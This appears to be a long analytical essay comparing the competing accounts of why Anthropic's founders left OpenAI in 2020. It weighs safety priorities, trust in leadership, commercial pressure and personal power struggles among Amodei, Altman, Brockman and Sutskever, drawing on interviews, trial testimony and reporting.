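| Priorities | Safety wasn't OpenAI's top priority | Leaders didn't take safety seriously (2025), but disagreements about safety weren't enough to leave (2026) | Wanted safety and responsibility at the forefront |
| Commercial pressure | Doesn't give it as the reason | Wanted a lab to be 75% public good (2020), but denies leaving over commercialization (2024) | Doesn't give it as a reason, and expected the new company to be commercial |
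| Trust in leaders | Doesn't raise it | Decisive (2026) | Praises the founders' integrity without criticizing OpenAI's leaders |
| Their own lab | Wanted a frontier lab that put safety first | Better to build your own vision than argue with someone else's | Easier to build their vision in a new company |

The founders agree most closely on the last point, that they wanted to run a lab their own way. That point is also the least revealing, because people who leave to start a company nearly always want the same thing.

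The serious difference is over trust. Mann attributes the departure entirely to safety ranking too low, but Amodei said in 2026 that a disagreement of that kind would not have been enough reason to leave. Both could be right about their own reasons. Amodei dealt directly with Altman and Brockman for years, so he could have left because of how they behaved while making decisions. Mann, an engineer and researcher, may have seen mostly the decisions themselves and left because of those.

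Which reason was stronger matters because each would have needed a different remedy. OpenAI might have kept the founders by giving safety more people or more say over releases if they left over priorities, but no promise would have helped if they thought its leaders were dishonest, since they wouldn't have believed it. Mann allowed that his former colleagues might honestly think the risk was small. Amodei doesn't grant that, and says they claimed to care about safety for reasons other than the ones they gave.

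The two reasons can also overlap. A leader who keeps calling safety the mission while putting something else first will eventually look insincere, and then "safety wasn't the top priority" and "we couldn't trust them" describe the same experience. Amodei's line about safety as a recruiting tool fits that reading well. But he treated the two reasons as separate in 2026, and Mann doesn't tie his complaint to honesty in the interviews discussed here.

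### The same pressure at Anthropic

In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself by doing more safety work than other companies. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "the pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible". The company was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold every year. The headline called this an admission that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits, though Amodei admitted only to the pressure and not to having given in to it.

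His sister made the conflict sound milder. At Stanford she said that safety and revenue clash less than people expect, because businesses want models that are reliable and don't make things up. She thought the two had been completely aligned until recently. Now models were improving so fast that Anthropic needed longer to understand the risks, while customers wanted the new model immediately. Her example was Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic held it back from general release while others patched their software. Release timing was also one of the decisions her brother couldn't control at OpenAI.

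None of this shows that the founders misstated their reasons in 2020. People can leave a company because of how it handles pressure and then face the same pressure themselves. Amodei had said, well before the Patel interview, that commercialization wasn't why he left. But if any of the founders hoped to escape commercial pressure by leaving, his remarks to Patel make it hard to believe that they could have. The remarks also make his 75 percent look optimistic, because a company that needs to multiply its revenue by ten each year will have trouble keeping its business side to the other 25 percent.

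Amodei now says a lab can avoid much of the conflict by picking the right customers. He told Bloomberg that consumer apps reward companies for keeping people hooked, while businesses pay for useful work, and that he had learned from other companies not to choose a business model that conflicts with his values. This can't be a reason for leaving OpenAI in 2020, because ChatGPT didn't exist yet and OpenAI was selling GPT-3 through an API, which is how Anthropic was still earning most of its revenue in mid-2025. The founders didn't leave with a better business in mind either. Amodei told Kahn, "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money."

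If both companies face the same pressure, it is fair to compare them by what each gives up for safety. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed the first Claude by about six months and so missed the chance to launch before ChatGPT. He also says that holding back Mythos has hurt the company commercially, and that cutting off customers in China cost it several hundred million dollars. These are his own figures, but they describe real sacrifices, and they are more specific than anything Mann offered about OpenAI's failures.

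Some people who know the company well are less impressed. By November 2026 it was a public company worth about $1 trillion and, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, was losing allies who had helped to make it. Shaya Zarkesh, who joined in October 2024, quit about three months before publishing an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. In it, Zarkesh (2026) accepts that the founders were sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but worries that people who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good will come to see keeping it ahead as a moral duty, and will more easily compromise on safety to do so. Zarkesh found that the company set a very high bar for any decision that might make it fall behind.

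Zarkesh arrived almost four years after the departures and can't say what happened at OpenAI. But the reasoning in the letter is older than Anthropic, since OpenAI's founders thought much the same about their own lab in 2015. If Zarkesh is right about how such a belief affects people, OpenAI's leaders could have been sincere about safety and still put it second. That would support Mann's complaint better than Amodei's.

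## How do OpenAI's people explain the split, and how much of it was personal?

OpenAI's leaders have said much less about the split than the people who left. Altman has made one general remark about safety researchers, and Brockman reportedly thinks the two sides disagreed over how openly to talk about AI. Sutskever, who was chief scientist in 2020 and resigned in 2024, gave the most specific account. Under oath, he described a fight over who would run research. Reporters have since described several years of quarrels among OpenAI's executives, many of them personal.

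### Altman

Altman has said little publicly about the split beyond thanking Amodei in December 2020. He came closest to explaining it in a 2026 New Yorker profile, when discussing why so many safety researchers had left OpenAI over the years. He said that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. The Decoder applied this to Anthropic's founders, but Altman didn't mention them in the remark.

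This explains little, because it describes a clash of temperament without saying what the two sides disagreed about. But Mann would probably recognize the attitude. He complained that Altman treated safety as one of three tribes, and here Altman talks about it as other people's culture.

Altman also said that some people want a leader who is completely sure of his views and never changes them, while AI changes very fast. That is a fair defense of changing a policy. For example, he warned in 2019 against releasing GPT-2 in full, and a few years later OpenAI was giving away far more capable models. But his point doesn't answer the charge that he told different people different things at the same time, which is closer to Amodei's complaint.

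Altman testified in Oakland on 12 May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit, which accused him and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. Lopatto and Field (2026), covering the day live for The Verge, wrote that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went through a list of people who had called Altman a liar or a schemer, including both Amodeis. Altman seemed confused, and after more than ten minutes the judge wanted Molo to move on. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman rejected similar testimony from four former colleagues and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He does not explain why the Amodeis left in either account.

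He did tell the jury that OpenAI had "incredible team spirit and teamwork", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The Amodeis would presumably disagree, but the case was about Musk's donations and OpenAI's change of structure, so neither side's lawyers had much reason to ask about the 2020 split.

### Brockman

Hagey's Wall Street Journal report of March 2026, *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, traces Brockman's view to a conversation in early 2016 at the San Francisco house where the Amodeis lived with Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who was engaged to Daniela and later sat on OpenAI's board. Brockman argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to broadcast the most optimistic forecasts. Amodei thought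 it would be better to tell the government first about sensitive questions, such as how fast AI was advancing.

Brockman concluded that the two men didn't want the public to know what was happening at the frontier. Years later he came to see the argument as an example of a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. This is Hagey's summary of his views, and she doesn't quote him.

Brockman's account has obvious problems as an explanation of the split. Amodei joined OpenAI a few months after that conversation and stayed up late with Brockman training AI to play video games, so the disagreement didn't stop them from working together at the time. Amodei has also become one of the most outspoken public figures on what AI will do to society. Still, Brockman may be describing a real dispute from the other side. Amodei wanted OpenAI to build bigger language models quickly and hold them back for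 a while, which Brockman could call secrecy even though Mann would call it caution.

Later in 2026 Brockman discussed OpenAI's history in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, but the departures of 2020 didn't come up. Asked about November 2023, when the board fired Altman and then took him back, Brockman blamed "interpersonal tensions" that the company hadn't dealt with early enough, and said OpenAI had carried "a lot of management debt" until a couple of years earlier. He also said daily life there is much like anywhere else, with somebody upset because "they didn't include them in the meeting", except that the stakes are enormous.

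He wasn't talking about Amodei, although Hagey reports the same grievance from 2018. Brockman hasn't said that the 2020 split was mostly about people, though someone who thinks that of the 2023 crisis may well think it of 2020 too. His testimony at the Musk trial doesn't seem to clarify this either. The Information reported that Molo spent Brockman's first day on the stand asking about Brockman's stake in OpenAI, worth close to $30 billion, and journal entries about getting rich.

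### Sutskever

Sutskever gave a deposition in the same lawsuit on 1 October 2025. Much of it concerned a 52-page memo he sent to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023, when he wanted them to fire Altman. He confirmed in court in May 2026 that he wrote the memo (Click2Houston, 2026).

In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of pitting people against each other and gave "Dario versus Greg, Ilya" as one example. According to the memo, Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman took no firm position. Sutskever explained in the deposition that he was faulting Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. He thought they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright, though he admitted he didn't know precisely what they were.

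The lawyers didn't ask how he knew about the demands or when Amodei had made them. He named Murati as his source for another example, "Daniela versus Mira", and said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from her too. He was a party to the dispute with Amodei, so he may have seen some of it himself, but as chief scientist he would also have lost authority over research if Amodei had got his way. At the deposition he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters.

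The demands are harder to date. Sutskever wrote the memo about three years after Amodei left. The demands could be from early 2018, when Amodei first bargained over who would be in charge, or from his last weeks at OpenAI, when he set similar conditions for staying.

Sutskever's account is still valuable because he was close to the events and testified under oath. He described Amodei's demand for authority and didn't mention safety. But he was compiling a list of Altman's failures as a manager, and nobody asked him why Amodei had wanted the authority.

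### The quarrels from 2017 to 2020

Hagey's report is the fullest chronology of the quarrels. She interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders, but doesn't say who told her what. She also quotes a few documents, such as an email from Altman to the board. Kevin Roose of The Atlantic published a second long account in September 2026, after interviewing more than 150 people for a book. He and Hagey agree on a lot, but they may have talked to some of the same people.

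The trouble began in 2017, when Universe, a project to train AI to play games and use computers as people do, was failing. Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing each employee's important contributions. OpenAI then fired between 10 and 20 percent of its 60 staff, including a future Anthropic co-founder. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel. They seem to have damaged his opinion of how Brockman and Sutskever ran OpenAI, though they had nothing to do with AI safety.

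Brockman's idea of selling AGI to governments dates from that autumn. It grew out of a presentation by an adviser Amodei had hired, who suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies and governments coordinate. According to *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, 龙's Chinese summary of Roose's article, five people described a plan by Brockman and Sutskever to auction rights to future AGI. The two men reasoned that governments would eventually take the technology from private companies, so OpenAI might as well get the money first.

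In December 2017 Amodei warned them and other executives by email that the plan would worsen an arms race, could lead to human rights atrocities and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roose that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. The two versions may be closer than they sound, because 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another summary of the article, describes countries putting in money and competing for priority in using AGI, which OpenAI could say isn't a sale.

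The email, like Amodei's 2020 memo, is good evidence because it was written before Anthropic existed. His objections in it were about harm to the world and OpenAI's mission.

Musk left in early 2018, and Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei said he would stay as long as those two weren't in charge, and Altman promised they wouldn't be. Then, in a meeting about who reported to whom, Amodei learned from Brockman that Altman had also promised Brockman and Sutskever that they could dismiss Altman if he did the job badly. Altman should have told Amodei about this second promise, whether or not it broke the first. He could argue that it didn't, since being able to dismiss the boss isn't the same as running the company, but Amodei could reply that people who can fire the boss are in charge whenever it matters.

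The next fight was over language models. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, had done the work that started the GPT series, and Brockman wanted to join the project. Dario Amodei, who was research director, didn't want him involved at all. Daniela Amodei led the project jointly with Radford, and when Altman lobbied for Brockman, she offered to step down rather than accept him. At a staff meeting, Dario listed his reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. Radford was mortified. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave in.

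The only reason Hagey reports is about working together, a problem that could come up at any company. Amodei may also have had safety reasons. According to 龙, he had come to see Brockman as power-hungry and reckless, and someone who believed that would want Brockman kept away from OpenAI's most promising technology. But neither account shows Amodei making that argument at the time.

Several complaints were about credit rather than safety. Amodei told people that Altman underplayed his role, and he was annoyed that Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast after contributing less to it than he had. In 2018 Brockman asked Amodei to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei got angry when he learned that it was for a meeting with Barack Obama he hadn't been invited to. When Altman made Amodei vice president of research in 2019, Altman told the board that Amodei would get as much publicity as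 Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

The truce lasted a few months. Altman then summoned the Amodeis to a meeting and accused them of plotting against him by getting colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another executive, so Daniela called that executive in, and the executive said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

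If Hagey's account is accurate, it is the clearest example of the dishonesty Amodei later complained about. But she places only four people in the room, two of whom now run Anthropic, and her report doesn't include Altman's version. Whether the Amodeis had really encouraged complaints also matters less than it might seem, because OpenAI's board was there to supervise Altman. Sutskever secretly complained to the board in 2023 for much the same reasons.

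By March 2020 the executives were getting on so badly that Altman asked them to review one another in writing. In his review, Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman, who read the review beforehand, called it "tough but fair". Daniela Amodei answered it point by point, and the argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review. Hagey doesn't report what the processes were, so it's unclear whether this was a dispute about safety, such as checks on what OpenAI could release, or ordinary office politics over matters like hiring or budgets.

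Roose also describes two quarrels that bear more directly on safety. During the Microsoft negotiations, Amodei insisted that Microsoft must not be able to veto a future sale of OpenAI, because a sale was the most likely way for OpenAI to keep its promise to help a safer rival. Altman told him Microsoft wouldn't agree. Later, while OpenAI was testing GPT-3 privately, Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved customers and got one. He later said he had found a longer list, which Altman had never mentioned. He counted both episodes among the times he thought Altman had misled him.

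In these accounts, the customer list comes closest to the example missing from Mann's interview, because it concerns who could use a powerful new model and whether a senior person responsible for the model knew. But the account doesn't identify the extra customers, so we can't tell whether any of them was a risk.

### What would have kept Amodei at OpenAI?

Toward the end of 2020, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. These conditions partly match the ones in Sutskever's memo, though Hagey doesn't mention Amodei asking to run all of research.

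Few chief executives would have agreed to these demands. A head of research who answers to the board is nearly a second chief executive, and Altman would also have had to choose between Amodei and a co-founder.

Meanwhile, according to 量子位, the seven future co-founders were using a secret Slack group to discuss whom to recruit, where to find money and how many chips they needed. They called their negotiations with OpenAI "The Divorce". The two sides discussed how many employees the group could take, how long to refrain from poaching, who could keep research materials and whether they could criticize each other in public. If they agreed not to criticize each other, that would help explain why both companies were so polite in 2020 and 2021.

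The seven announced their exit at an all-staff video meeting in December. Clark had just typed that he loved everyone when OpenAI removed the seven from the call, cut off their email and locked their laptops. Many companies do the same to anyone leaving for a competitor, brutal as it sounds.

### Was it about power or safety?

Hagey accepts that the founders left over safety and adds that they fought over "power and credit". The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* similarly says her report supports the safety explanation while showing that personal slights and power struggles were part of the split.

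A more cynical reader could go further and conclude that Amodei cited safety to make a power struggle he couldn't win look respectable. The complaints about Obama, the podcast and publicity support that view, as does the fight over the language project. His conditions for staying support it best. As Hagey and Sutskever report them, he asked for a better position and for Brockman to be out of his way, not for slower releases or more computing power for alignment research. Hao writes in *Empire of AI* that Anthropic later made use of its reputation for safety, but its founders may still have cared about safety before it benefited them.

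Even if the split was about power, it was also about safety, because whoever ran OpenAI decided which customers got GPT-3, what Microsoft could veto and whether to take money from rival governments. Amodei had argued about all three. By late 2020 he also no longer trusted Altman's promises, so he needed authority that Altman couldn't take back. Reporting to the board of a nonprofit with a duty to humanity would have given him some of that authority.

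This explains the conditions at least as well as ambition does, but it doesn't explain the anger about Obama. Neither view quite fits the layoffs, since Amodei objected to them as cruel.

Trial testimony suggests that Amodei cared about safety well before the worst quarrels. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, told the jury about a meeting at which he called Musk's rushed plans for AGI reckless and Musk called him a jackass. Amodei and another colleague, David Luan, then gave Achiam a joke trophy with a golden jackass and the words "Never stop being a jackass for safety". The trophy doesn't prove that Amodei cared about safety, but it fits the 2017 email, and Achiam had no obvious reason to make Amodei look good.

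The struggle for power also explains Amodei's departure better than it explains why most of the others followed him. A quarrel over who met Obama can't have been a strong reason for a dozen people to give up good jobs. As far as these accounts show, Olah, Brown and Mann weren't competing with Brockman for publicity. They may have left out of loyalty to the Amodeis, who managed most of the co-founders, or because a new company offered them more freedom.

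Both views fit what happened after the board fired Altman in November 2023. Sutskever testified that within days the board held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodeis, about merging the two companies and having Anthropic take over OpenAI's leadership. He didn't know which side had suggested it. He recalled that Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Drew pointed out in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that a merger could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI. By then OpenAI was far more commercial than the company he had left. If he was willing to consider running it, he can't have found the business itself intolerable, and the people in charge of it mattered more.

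Mann left nearly all of this out on the podcast. He mentioned "a lot of tension" and Altman's three tribes, but not Brockman, the government plan, the conflicting promises, the accusation of plotting or the conditions for staying. He may not have known about some of them, since they happened among executives and he wasn't one. He is more likely to have heard about the fight over the language project, because Amodei argued it in front of the staff and Mann went on to help build GPT-3. By leaving it out, he made the split sound more like a disagreement about principles than it was.
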